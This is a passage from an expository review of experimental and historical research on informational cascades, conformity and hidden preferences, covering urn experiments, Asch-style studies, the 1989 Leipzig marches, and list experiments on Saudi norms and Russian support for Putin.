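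These results can be reconciled with those from Strasbourg because a longer line gives more people the chance to deviate. If each person has a 10 percent chance of deviating, ten people in a row will all conform about 35 percent of the time, but 38 people will do so only 2 percent of the time. A cascade can therefore be unlikely to last even if each person in it is unlikely to deviate. Goeree and colleagues also found that the chance of a break fell as a cascade went on, which agrees with the Strasbourg figures. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2005), in *Are longer cascades more stable?*, found the same pattern in data from several laboratories, where people were more willing to follow larger crowds.

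The accuracy of the signals also matters. The balls in these long lines were weak evidence, so early leads were often wrong and people had less reason to trust them. In one extra session, where the balls indicated the correct answer three times out of four, the first cascade lasted to the end in 28 of 30 lines of twenty people.

### What a mistake reveals

Goeree and colleagues explain these cycles with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes, mostly when mistakes are cheap, and everyone knows it. If π is how likely a person thinks it is that the urn is mostly blue, she guesses blue with probability

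1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 − 2π)))

λ measures how closely a participant's choices follow the evidence. When λ is zero, she guesses at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always picking the more likely urn. Goeree and colleagues estimated λ at about 6.

Suppose signals are right two times out of three and earlier guesses make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of blue. Someone who then draws yellow still thinks blue is twice as likely, but with λ at 6 she guesses yellow 12 percent of the time. Someone who draws blue is more confident in blue and guesses yellow only 1 percent of the time. A person who guesses yellow therefore probably drew yellow. In the experiment, 84 percent of the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it.

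By Bayes' rule, one guess of yellow lowers the odds that the urn is mostly blue from 4 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. The next person will then say yellow 42 percent of the time if she draws yellow, but only 2 percent of the time if she draws blue. If the urn is mostly blue, most people draw blue and the old cascade soon resumes. A mostly yellow urn has twice as many yellow balls, so a second and third dissenter are more likely to appear. Mistakes let private evidence back into the record, as the stubborn students do in the model by Peres and colleagues. Goeree and colleagues proved that in their model, shared beliefs eventually converge on the truth, though individuals keep making mistakes.

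The same errors help explain why long runs are persuasive. If people whose ball contradicts the crowd sometimes guess against it, each new guess that agrees with the crowd adds a little evidence that the crowd is right. In the example, another guess of blue raises the odds in favor of blue from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1. Once the odds reach 10 to 1, someone who draws yellow will guess yellow less than 2 percent of the time.

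However, errors alone don't produce enough dissent early on. The model fits Goeree and colleagues' data much better if it also assumes that people give their own ball too much weight, counting it as about two and a half balls. For the urn in the example, a yellow ball would then divide the odds by 5.5 instead of 2, which more than outweighs two guesses of blue. A longer run of blue guesses can still outweigh the yellow ball. This would explain why participants are slow to join a cascade and yet reluctant to leave one that has lasted.

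The better-informed students in Strasbourg placed more confidence in long runs than errors alone can explain, since an extra guess should have added only a little to it. When Ziegelmeyer and Koessler's team fitted a single error rate to everyone's reasoning, it described the ordinary participants fairly well but not the better-informed ones. Those students behaved as if the people they watched made fewer mistakes than they did themselves and took little notice of one another's guesses. If that were true, each guess would be nearly as informative as seeing another ball. Kübler and Weizsäcker's experiment with paid signals points to a similar limit, because it found that people use only short chains of reasoning. They consider what the person ahead might know, but are much less accurate about what that person inferred from the people ahead of her.

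### When following the crowd is costly

Following the crowd did the Strasbourg students no harm, so it could have been sensible. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) gave some participants signals so accurate that ignoring them to follow the crowd was a clear mistake. In each of nine sessions in Munich, seven people made guesses that later participants could see. Each of the seven had a signal in the form of a ball, which indicated the right answer two times out of three. Eight others watched and made their own guesses, which nobody else saw. In one part of the session, the watchers' balls were right six times out of seven.

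Such a ball multiplies the odds by 6. March and Ziegelmeyer estimated from the actual guesses that even a large majority was only about as informative as two ordinary balls, which together multiply the odds by 4. But when four or more people formed the majority against them, the watchers guessed against their own ball about half the time, although the majority had at most about a 40 percent chance of being right. The watchers made the best available guess 98 percent of the time before seeing anyone else's guess and 92 percent of the time afterwards, so they would have done better without seeing the others' guesses.

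March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to find the cause. In one, watchers saw the balls that earlier players had drawn, so they did not have to infer how other people had reasoned. They still gave in to a contrary majority too readily, and 14 percent were classed as conformists. The share rose to 44 percent when watchers observed computers that they knew were following the theory's strategy exactly, because many treated the computers' guesses as fresh evidence even when the computers were only copying. It was 34 percent with human predecessors, perhaps because watchers were unsure how other people guess and so were more cautious.

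The result with computers is especially useful for telling the mechanisms apart, because people have no reason to seek a computer's approval. The watchers were misreading evidence, so an informational process can produce excessive agreement without social pressure.

Among real people, cascades are fragile mainly early on or when everyone's evidence is weak. These experiments suggest that a modest public audit might end a cascade after two identical choices but fail after five. By then, the audit might have to be much stronger or include information about how little evidence the crowd had. The students' beliefs suggest this information would help, but none of these experiments tested whether it would end a cascade.

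### Guesses without names

Participants in these experiments usually sat apart, communicated only through their guesses, and earned money only for being right. Nobody could punish a dissenter or reward someone for agreeing. This lack of reputational pressure makes the experiments good tests of informational cascades, but it also means they can't show how long a cascade would last if dissenters were punished.

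The laboratory tests include one comparison between visible and hidden choices. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, gave two groups equally accurate signals but let later participants see the guesses of only one group. People whose guesses were visible stuck to their own signal more often, unless the case for following the crowd was strong. In the 2018 experiment, when the crowd had a 50 to 60 percent chance of being right, 73 percent of participants with medium-quality signals followed it if their guesses were hidden, compared with 45 percent if their guesses were visible.

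March and Ziegelmeyer attribute the difference to altruism. Someone who reveals her own evidence may guess wrong, but she helps those who come later. Visibility thus made people conform less when the only thing at stake was what others could learn from them, whereas it made people conform more at the second warehouse meeting.

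## Experiments that separate learning from conformity

Unlike participants in the urn experiments, people outside the laboratory usually have several reasons at once to follow others. To separate these reasons, experimenters have hidden people's answers from one another, changed what they earn, offered them a look at worthless guesses, and let an outsider punish them.

One reason to follow involves neither evidence nor a sanction. Some people simply like doing what others do, and would do it even if nobody ever found out. A person who fears a sanction conforms when d × r × m, the chance of being found out times the weight of approval times the majority's margin, exceeds c, her cost of pretending. If she also has a taste for agreement of strength a, the condition becomes

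(d × r + a) × m > c

Complete secrecy sets d to zero but leaves a unchanged, so she may still join a large enough majority. A secret ballot may therefore fail to end a cascade that depends on a taste for agreement. Hiding the others' choices as well would remove the effect of that taste, but it would also stop her from learning from those choices.

### Private answers

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 students on a line-judging task. The rest of each student's group called out the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 comparisons. On those 12, the students answered wrongly 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for students who judged the lines alone. About a quarter of the 123 never gave a wrong answer, and another quarter gave at least eight.

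The other members had instructions not to look at the student or act surprised, so he would have had to imagine any disapproval. At one of the three colleges, the student often sat among friends and acquaintances he would have to face afterwards. Students there had the lowest error rate, at 33.4 percent compared with 43.0 and 39.3 percent at the other two, although they should have conformed most if students were mainly afraid of disapproval. The differences could be due to chance, and the college also taught its students to value independence, which may have offset the effect of sitting with friends.

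Subjects behind partitions averaged 5.92 errors, which Deutsch and Gerard attributed to learning. But in another condition, subjects first wrote their own answer on a pad and wiped it clean after each comparison, so nobody else would see it. They averaged only 3.90 errors, although the others' answers were equally good evidence. Learning therefore can't easily explain all 5.92 errors, unless writing an answer down made people surer of it. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that the pad kept subjects from misremembering what they had first seen.

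Subjects who wrote their answers on signed sheets for the experimenter to collect averaged just 1.38 errors. Being observed can therefore make people conform less if the observer will see their independent judgment and might think badly of them for abandoning it. Subjects whose answers are hidden from the group but not from the experimenter still have an audience.

Making the task harder doesn't separate the motives either. Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertain people to yield more to both evidence and social pressure. Their subjects made more errors when judging the lines from memory. Those who began with the memory task also made more errors over the whole session than the others did (an average of 5.71 compared with 4.12), perhaps because giving in once made it easier to give in again.

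### Paying for accuracy

Paying people for correct answers should reduce conformity among those who repeat an answer they know is wrong, but not among those who follow because they think the others are right. Franzen and Mader (2023) used this difference in *The power of social influence*, a replication of Asch's experiment in which 210 students in Bern each answered aloud among five confederates. Students who weren't paid for accuracy gave the group's wrong answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who earned one Swiss franc per correct answer.

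The fall suggests that some of the unpaid students had knowingly given wrong answers. The 25 percent that remained could include students who believed the group and students who thought a franc was too little to make up for standing out.

Paying people for accuracy should have a different effect when they can't easily find the answer themselves, because they then have more reason to consult others. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) in which participants heard two confederates agree on the wrong answer before trying to identify people they had seen. When the task was easy, a $20 prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent. When it was difficult, the prize increased conformity. This is what one would expect if people mostly conformed knowingly on easy questions and mostly treated others' answers as evidence on difficult ones.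 But the sample was small, with 90 people divided among four conditions.

Bhanot and Williamson (2020) found a similar effect online. Their 391 participants answered trivia questions with the most popular answer displayed, and chose that answer more often when correct answers earned more. Franzen and Mader consider this at odds with their own result, but people can see for themselves which line is longer, whereas they may not know the answer to a trivia question.

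An experimenter can't pay for accuracy when a question has no correct answer. Franzen and Mader also asked their students five political questions. Seventy-two percent of students said that trade unions should have more power when the confederates all said so, compared with 29 percent when the confederates all said no. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The students answered only aloud, never in private, so the experiment cannot show how many had changed their minds.

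Other people's answers can affect opinions even when responses are secret. In a 1955 study by Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader also review, people answered anonymously but saw what others had supposedly said. Of those who saw others agree that a society could suspend free speech when it felt threatened, 58 percent agreed too, compared with 19 percent of those who answered alone. Sanctions seem unlikely to explain much of this difference. But someone who respects the other participants might reconsider her opinion because theirs differs, so learning and a taste for agreement both remain possible explanations.

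### Paying for agreement

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, had participants play a version of the urn game under three payment rules, keeping the evidence the same. Under one rule, each person earned money for being right, and cascades formed as they had in Anderson and Holt's experiment. Under another, everyone's pay depended on whether the majority was right, and cascades became much rarer. This rule gives early players a reason to reveal their own evidence to those who come later.

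Under the third rule, people earned more for matching the majority than for being right, and cascades again formed often. These cascades would look like those under the first rule, but they should respond differently to public evidence. Suppose the first four of seven players have said blue, and the experimenter then empties the urn, showing everyone that it is mostly yellow. The next player will say yellow if paid only for being right, but will still say blue if paid more for matching the majority, because four of the seven have already settled what the majority will be.

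Hung and Plott's third rule shows that a reward for agreement is enough to sustain a cascade, but not how often people want to agree when nobody pays them to. The experimenters also paid the reward under a rule they had announced, whereas a person who fears her colleagues' disapproval has to guess how severe it will be.

### Worthless guesses

In *Conformity in the Lab*, Goeree and Yariv (2006) tested whether people prefer to agree with others even when the others' guesses contain no information. Their 218 participants tried to guess which of two urns was in use. Before guessing, each could see either a ball from the urn or the guesses of earlier participants, but not both. These guesses all came from participants who had not seen a ball, so anyone who wanted to be right should have chosen the ball every time.

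Participants chose to see the guesses 34 percent of the time, even though this cost them money and nobody could punish them for choosing the ball. Of those who chose the guesses, 88 percent followed them. Goeree and Yariv concluded that many people have a taste for conforming that does not depend on information.

Some participants may also have been confused. A participant who doesn't understand the choice and picks at random will choose the guesses half the time and seem to have a taste for agreement. Goeree and Yariv answered that mistakes should become rarer when they cost more. When the researchers multiplied the stakes by five, participants chose the guesses more often than before, about half the time.

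This is good evidence against carelessness, and the high rate of following also counts against random choice. But neither rules out a sincere misunderstanding. Someone who wrongly thinks the guesses are informative will choose them, follow them, and perhaps rely on them even more when the stakes are high. Goeree and Yariv could have tested for this by paying participants to estimate how often the guesses were right, as the experimenters in Strasbourg did with beliefs about the urn.

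### When the guesses are worth something

Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, raised the related objection that the ball was always the better choice in Goeree and Yariv's experiment, so any mistake looked like a preference for following others. In standard urn experiments, following the others is usually the best choice after the first few guesses, so most mistakes look like a preference for one's own evidence.

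Duffy and colleagues therefore varied how informative the earlier guesses were. Their 128 participants in Edinburgh played in lines of two and four, and everyone played in every position. Each person after the first chose between seeing all the earlier guesses and seeing a ball that indicated the right answer 66.7 percent of the time, whatever their position. The table compares these choices with how often following the earlier guesses would have given the right answer.

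| Position | Participants who chose the guesses | Accuracy of the guesses if everyone before had used a ball correctly | Accuracy of the guesses in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of two | 27.6% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| Second of four | 17.2% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| Third of four | 59.1% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| Fourth of four | 83.6% | 74.1% | 66.2% |

The third person gains nothing from seeing two guesses instead of one. Both guesses are right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. They disagree with probability 4/9, and she is then right only half the time. Her chance of being right is therefore 4/9 + 2/9, or 2/3, the same as with a ball. Yet most people in this position chose the guesses. Duffy and colleagues call this tie neglect, because people seem to forget that the two guesses might disagree.

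Even the fourth person would have done very slightly better by looking at a ball than at the three earlier guesses. Three independent guesses would have been more informative than a ball, but most people in third place had copied others instead of looking at a ball, and some people had guessed against the evidence they saw. The fourth person could hardly have known this in advance, and choosing the guesses barely reduced her chance of being right.

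The jump from 17 to 59 percent between the second and third positions suggests that many people simply counted how many guesses they would see. A participant who did this in Goeree and Yariv's experiment would also have preferred several worthless guesses to one informative ball. The 34 percent in that experiment is therefore better evidence of an upper limit on the taste for agreement than of its size. But a taste for agreement may also grow with the number of people to agree with, so the jump doesn't rule it out.

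People in second place chose the ball 82.8 percent of the time when two others would follow them and 72.4 percent of the time when nobody would, even though their own chance of winning was the same in both cases. Duffy and colleagues suggest that some people wanted to give later players better information. March and Ziegelmeyer gave the same explanation for why people with visible guesses followed the crowd less. Alternatively, people may think differently about a group of four than about a pair, and neither explanation involves a fear of standing out.

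### A penalty for the odd one out

None of these designs includes an explicit sanction for dissent. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020), in *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity*, added one in experiments with 745 students in Konstanz. Groups of three answered difficult knowledge questions and chose between pairs of paintings. An evaluator from outside the group then saw their choices and had to select one member, who lost €10 in some sessions and gained €10 in others. In a third version, group members saw one another's choices but nobody evaluated them.

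To measure conformity, Dvorak and colleagues needed to know what each student would have chosen without seeing the others' choices. If they had asked the same question twice, students might have repeated their first answer to appear consistent. So they had each student compare both paintings with a third one and rate the strength of her preferences. If she preferred painting A to the third painting, and the third painting to B, they predicted that she would choose A over B. They used the same method for the knowledge questions.

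A threat of punishment encourages conformity when dissent is riskier than agreement. Suppose two of a group's three members have chosen painting A, and the evaluator punishes someone whose taste differs from hers. If the third member also chooses A, each member has a one-in-three chance of losing €10. If the third member chooses B, she will be punished whenever the evaluator prefers A. Since the other two chose A, the evaluator is at least as likely to prefer A as B, even allowing for the third member's own liking for B, so choosing B carries at least a 50 percent risk.

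If the selected person receives a reward instead, standing out can be the better choice. A student who disagrees with both others wins the whole prize if the evaluator shares her taste. In the model, she should stick with her own choice unless about 79 percent or more of people share the popular taste. If fewer than about 70 percent share it, even a student who agrees with the other two should pretend to disagree.

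The students behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. Dvorak and colleagues' estimates imply the following chances that a student with almost no preference of her own would switch to the option both others had chosen. A chance of 50 percent would mean the others had no influence.

| Task | Possible reward | No evaluation | Possible punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 67% | 82% | 88% |
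| Paintings | 54% | 70% | 80% |

The difference between the last two columns measures how much the penalty added. Conformity without evaluation is harder to interpret. On the knowledge questions, students could learn from one another's answers. Paintings have no correct answer, but students still moved toward the others' choices. They may have liked agreeing, or taken a second look at a painting because two others preferred it. They might also have cared what the other members thought, since everyone's choices were visible within the group.

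The possible penalty affected some students far more than others. On the knowledge questions, about half of those who faced it switched to the majority's answer almost every time they could, while the rest conformed moderately. When students could win a reward instead, 13 to 35 percent of them, depending on the task, deliberately moved away from the others. In a separate task, groups of four designed colours and submitted them to an evaluator, who gave or took away €2 each round. Students moved toward one another's colours to avoid the penalty and away from them to win the reward.

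A reward for standing out could therefore break up a reputational cascade, but would also make dissent harder to interpret. If colleagues know someone could win a prize by objecting, they can't be sure that her objection reflects her evidence or her wishes.

The fear of punishment also involved some learning, because students didn't know the evaluator's taste and the others' choices helped them guess what she would punish. Evaluators tended to punish people whose tastes or opinions differed from their own. Dvorak and colleagues cite an experiment by Robin and colleagues (2014) in which people who knew an evaluator's preferences adjusted their own choices to match. Revealing the evaluator's taste in advance would show how much of the conformity comes from using the majority to predict it.

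The experiment did not produce a full cascade, because students saw only choices that others had made independently, not those made after seeing the majority.

### Owning what a friend owns

In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* (2014), Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues separated two motives among clients of a Brazilian brokerage who were investing their own money. They recruited pairs of friends or relatives and offered one member of each pair a risky investment unavailable elsewhere. If that person wanted to buy it, a lottery decided whether they could. The broker then offered the same investment to the second member.

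Some of these second investors heard nothing about their friend's decision, and 42 percent of them chose to buy. Others learned that their friend had wanted to buy but had lost the lottery. They knew as much about his opinion as if he had won, but they could not own the investment together with him. Of these, 71 percent chose to buy. Among those who learned that their friend had wanted the investment and obtained it, 93 percent chose to buy.

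Learning that the friend wanted the investment therefore raised purchases by 29 percentage points, and the friend's owning it added another 22. The lottery makes this comparison convincing because chance alone decided which friends obtained the investment, so winning was not evidence of its quality.

The effect of ownership did not require a sanction, but a taste for agreement is only one of several possible reasons for it. Investors might have enjoyed having something to discuss with their friend, or disliked missing a return that he earned. In a follow-up survey, some said they wanted to keep up with him. Someone with this motive might not care about matching a friend's losses, whereas someone who simply likes agreement would.

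One effect could also reverse without the other. If the friend sold the investment because he needed cash, the second investor would lose the benefit of owning it with him but would have no reason to think worse of its prospects.

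## Evidence on hidden preferences from history, the field and the laboratory

The participants in these experiments had little reason to hide their preferences. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes hide them for decades, as East Germans may have done before 1989.

### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

In June 1953, half a million East Germans took part in a revolt, which the government put down by force. The country then had no mass demonstrations until the autumn of 1989, according to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). On 4 September, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* On 25 September, about 5,000 people marched after the Monday prayers for peace. The police were so surprised that they did not intervene, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*. By 23 October, the crowd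 had grown to an estimated 250,000, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell within days. The people of Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row, ending on 18 December.

*Now out of Never* explains the protests by hidden opposition, which became safer to show as the crowds grew.

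Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, interprets the same marches differently. In her account, people who had suffered under the government did not know how common their experience was. Large crowds showed this both to them and to people who had thought the government tolerable. The marches therefore changed what people believed about the regime as well as what they dared to say. Lohmann calls this an informational cascade, but it is almost the opposite of one in the economists' strict sense. Students in the urn game stop revealing their evidence once a cascade begins, whereas each march in Leipzig revealed more evidence.

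The two accounts lead to different expectations about the marches.

| | Hidden opposition (Kuran) | Evidence about the regime (Lohmann) |
|---|---|---|
| Who marches first | People who find pretence hardest to bear or fear the penalty least | Highly motivated activists |
| Why others follow | A bigger crowd makes it safer to show what they already want | A bigger crowd than expected suggests that the regime is worse than they thought |
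| Whose presence matters most | Anyone's, since each person adds to the numbers | Moderates', since activists would march anyway |
| What could stop the growth | A gap in people's thresholds, or a heavier penalty | A smaller crowd than people expected |
| What ends the marches | People can express their wishes safely in other ways | The marches have nothing more to reveal |

Suppose 70,000 people march one Monday, everyone expects 100,000 the next week, and 80,000 come. If people are waiting for a crowd large enough to make joining safe, the march should keep growing, because it is larger than the week before. If they are using turnout to judge how widespread discontent is, the march may shrink, because discontent now seems less widespread than they had thought. To apply this test, a researcher would need to know what turnout people had expected.

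Lohmann analysed 42 demonstrations, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She found that they died out slowly after the regime's failings had become public, and she attributes this to their declining value as information. A simple threshold model doesn't predict this decline, since 300,000 people who have lost their fear should keep marching. But hidden opposition can explain it if we also assume that East Germans no longer had to march to show their opposition once they could complain and vote freely.

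The rapid growth in turnout fits both Kuran's and Lohmann's accounts. As Slee points out, Lohmann also assumes safety in numbers, so her marchers have the same reason as Kuran's to join a growing crowd. People may also have learned about the danger from the police. When officers stood aside on 25 September, they gave evidence about the risk of punishment, but not about how well the government ran the country or how many people opposed it.

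For *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents at the end of 1990. They concluded that political discontent did more than economic discontent to lead people to protest. According to Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, Opp's team also found that opposition groups did little to get others to march. Dale's own impression was that members of these groups were considerably more likely than other people to attend, but he deferred to the survey. If the crowds did consist mainly of ordinary citizens, they would have been especially informative in Lohmann's account, and they would have been what Kuran expected if discontent was widespread.

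A sudden revolt doesn't even require hidden opposition or new evidence about the regime. Lohmann gives an example in which ten people all want a change of government, which will happen if at least three of them protest. Each values the change at 1 and has a private cost of protesting, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A protester makes a difference only if exactly two of the other nine protest, so each person protests if the probability of this exceeds her cost. If everyone protests when her cost is below some level C, then C is also the probability that any one of them protests, and it must satisfy

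36 C² (1 − C)⁷ = C

The solutions to this equation between 0 and 1 are zero, about 0.036 and about 0.28. The revolt's corresponding chances of success are zero, about 0.5 percent and about 57 percent. The same ten people could therefore stay at home or bring down the government, depending only on what they expect one another to do.

### What Saudi men thought their neighbours thought

Researchers can look for hidden preferences more directly by asking people what they think and what they guess others think. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, did this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They answered anonymously on their phones, and every second chair faced backwards so that nobody could see his neighbour's screen.

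Of these men, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. About three-quarters guessed too low.

Half of the men were shown the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Their sign-up rate rose from 21 to about 33 percent, while the figure made no difference to the rest.

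The researchers telephoned the men three to five months later and obtained usable answers from about three-quarters of them. Sixteen percent of the wives whose husbands had seen the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. Six percent had interviewed for one, compared with 1 percent of the others. The sample was too small to show whether more wives had found work. The men who had seen the figure still believed that more of their neighbours approved, so the effect of a single correction had lasted for months.

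These results suggest that many of the men had held back because they expected disapproval. But people can also change their minds when they learn that others approve. Among the 65 men who had opposed women working, the sign-up rate rose from about 11 to 22 percent, possibly because of persuasion, social pressure or chance. Persuasion can't explain the main result, because the effect was just as large among men who already approved. Some of these men might still have concluded that more employers would be willing to hire their wives.

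The men could be this mistaken without lying to one another. In a further survey, many said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and they badly misjudged the general opinion, while men who often discussed it were nearly right. Evidently, people can keep an unpopular norm in place by staying silent, just as they can by misstating their views.

Bursztyn and colleagues also worked with a survey company that was recruiting interviewers. About 300 women could choose between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Some were first told that 82 percent of young married Saudi men approved of women working outside the home. Of these women, 33 percent chose the malls, compared with 18 percent of the others, and 26 percent turned up for that job, compared with 15 percent. In both experiments, people responded to poll results.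 For a cascade to follow, other families would have to notice the women who went out to work and become more willing to do the same.

The answers also depend on the exact question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. They too underestimated support for women's employment, but questions about its effect on the family produced a very different pattern. A man can sincerely believe that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home.

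### Counting answers without seeing them

Some of the Saudi men may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this with a list experiment in a national survey. In a list experiment, people in one randomly chosen group see a list of statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. Another group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. By this method, 80 percent of men supported women's right to work outside the home, compared with 82 percent who said so when asked directly.

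Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used list experiments to test whether Russians who told pollsters they supported Vladimir Putin meant it. In one version, described in PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, the short list named the politicians Zhirinovsky, Zyuganov and Mironov, and the longer one added Putin. iStories' *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (2024) reports the results for January 2015. People shown the short list supported 1.11 of the politicians on average, and people shown the longer one supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 gives an estimate of 81 percent support for Putin, compared with the 86 percent who said they supported him when interviewers asked directly.

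The five-point gap could come from preference falsification or from the method. PONARS Eurasia describes a check that used foreign leaders and added Fidel Castro to the longer list. Russians had no obvious reason to hide their opinion of Castro, yet the list estimate of his support was nine points below the 60 percent who expressed it directly. Making a list longer seems to lower people's counts, and an effect of that size would more than explain the gap for Putin.

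Another bias could make the estimate of Putin's support too high rather than too low. Someone who supports nobody on the longer list would have to answer "none", which reveals that she doesn't support Putin. If she is afraid, she may say "one" instead. Frye and colleagues found little evidence of this.

Lists also give imprecise estimates because the politicians other than Putin add variation unrelated to him. Suppose 800 people see each list and their counts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference is then √(1/800 + 1/800), or 0.05, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If all 1,600 people answered a direct question and 86 percent said yes, the margin would be less than two points. A list experiment of this size could detect pretence by much of the population, but not by a few percent, which might be enough to start a cascade.

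Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). Their list estimates of Putin's support were 10 to 20 points below the opinion polls. But lists without sensitive names again produced estimates that were too low, so the larger gap is not clear evidence that more people were pretending to support him.

List experiments partly answer Slee's objection about diagnosing hidden preferences in hindsight, because they can provide evidence against a claim of mass pretence while a government is still in power, as they did for Russia in 2015. They can't show how firmly people hold the views they report, or whether people would keep those views after learning that others disagree.

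### An election result as a signal

If people hide a view because they think it is unpopular, learning that it is popular should change what they do in public but not in private. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018. Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, while Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell half of the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had.

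Each participant could then authorise a donation to a group that campaigns for much less immigration. The researchers quoted its founder as saying that European-American culture needed a European-American majority. Authorising the donation cost participants nothing and earned them an extra dollar. Half knew that their decision would remain anonymous. The others read a notice suggesting that people from their area might be able to see their decision on a website.

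Among participants who had read that Clinton won, significantly fewer agreed to the donation when they thought others might see their decision. This difference disappeared among those who had read that Trump won. The news about Trump did not affect anonymous decisions, so the change came entirely from people who thought others might see theirs. Some participants may have agreed only to earn the dollar, but everyone had the same chance to earn it, so the payment is unlikely to explain the difference. This is strong evidence that the news made people more willing to reveal a view and did not persuade them of it.

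An earlier online experiment used the election itself as the signal. In the weeks before the November 2016 vote, people were less likely to donate if an interviewer would know than if they were anonymous. After Trump's victory, this difference disappeared.

Bursztyn and colleagues then measured the social sanction for donating. They asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and a person who had donated to the anti-immigration group. The Democrats gave similar amounts to anonymous donors and to people who had donated publicly where Clinton had won, but significantly more to people who had donated publicly where Trump had won.

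The researchers explain this by what observers can infer from a public donation. Suppose 40 percent of people in a Clinton area are hostile to immigrants and only they donate, so any donor there must be hostile. In a Trump area, suppose 60 percent are hostile and all of them donate, along with a quarter of the tolerant people, who want to fit in. Hostile people then make up 60 of every 70 donors, or about 86 percent. An observer in the Trump area can't be sure that a donor is hostile, so she has less reason to punish him.

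This gives a preference-falsification cascade a second way to sustain itself. As a view appears more popular, people who hold it expect fewer others to object, and those who do object punish people less for expressing it, because some of them may be pretending. Testing for hysteresis would also require telling the same participants that the view has become unpopular again and seeing whether they keep expressing it.

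### A poll that tells people what they already know

In a laboratory, experimenters can set each participant's preference by paying them for particular choices, so they know who is acting against their own preference. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler used this to study what they call conformity traps, in which a group keeps to a harmful practice because any member who abandoned it alone would lose. Bursztyn and colleagues note that opinion polls helped groups to change even though the participants had full information about the situation.

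A simple game shows how a group can be trapped without any misunderstanding. Ten people have always chosen blue, but all of them now prefer green, which is worth 4 points more to each. Everyone also loses a point for each other person who chooses a different colour. The first to switch would gain 4 points and lose 9. Someone who sees k others on green loses 9 − k points for mismatches if she switches and k points if she stays, so she switches if

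4 − (9 − k) > −k

This is true once k is at least 3, so three people must move before anyone else gains by following, even if all ten know that everyone prefers green. If the whole group moves and their preferences later return to blue by the same margin, they will be stuck on green until three people go back.

A poll can help such a group by giving people a reason to expect that others are about to change their behaviour. In Riyadh, a poll instead corrected a mistake about what neighbours wanted. Since a poll can have either effect, an experimenter who sees a norm collapse after one can't conclude that people had misjudged one another unless she asked for their guesses beforehand. Smerdon and colleagues found that uncertainty about what others want can also matter.

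### What people remember having wanted

Researchers who study revolutions seldom have such guesses. In a survey taken a year later, Opp, Voss and Gern asked the people of Leipzig whether they had thought in 1989 that their own participation would make a difference, and many said yes. The revolution had succeeded by then, and Lohmann doubted that they would have given the same answers if it had failed. Opp replied that the surveys reveal far more about protesters' attitudes than her formal model does, and that the protesters had overestimated their chances. The surveys are better evidence about attitudes than a model with no data, but they cannot separate a belief that led someone to march from one that he formed after the march succeeded.

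Earlier records of private opinion do exist for East Germany, where the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig had been polling young people for years. Both *Now out of Never* and Lohmann use its data. The institute usually questioned more than 1,000 people at a time, in writing and in groups so that nobody could identify an individual's answers. Its samples did not represent the whole population. Lohmann thought that the polls had hardly influenced the revolution, because most people never learned the results.

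Hale and Colton (2017), in *Who Defects?*, avoided relying on memory by asking the same Russians twice about their support for the country's dominant party, first in 2008, when it was at its strongest, and again shortly after many of its supporters deserted it in 2011 and 2012. Those who deserted early tended to be less vulnerable to social pressure and to think that the regime had less support, as a theory of sanctions would predict. They also relied more on other people to interpret events, which suggests that they were also learning from others. Neither enthusiasm for democracy nor the mass media played much part.

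Hale and Colton concluded that informational and reputational processes had both contributed. Their interviews establish the order of events better than recollections could, but they recorded only what people were willing to tell an interviewer. Someone who reported supporting the party in 2008 but not in 2012 may have changed her mind, or she may have felt free to say what she had thought all along. A list experiment in both years could have helped to separate these explanations for the population as a whole, though not for any individual respondent.

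## Language-model agents that treat others' choices as evidence

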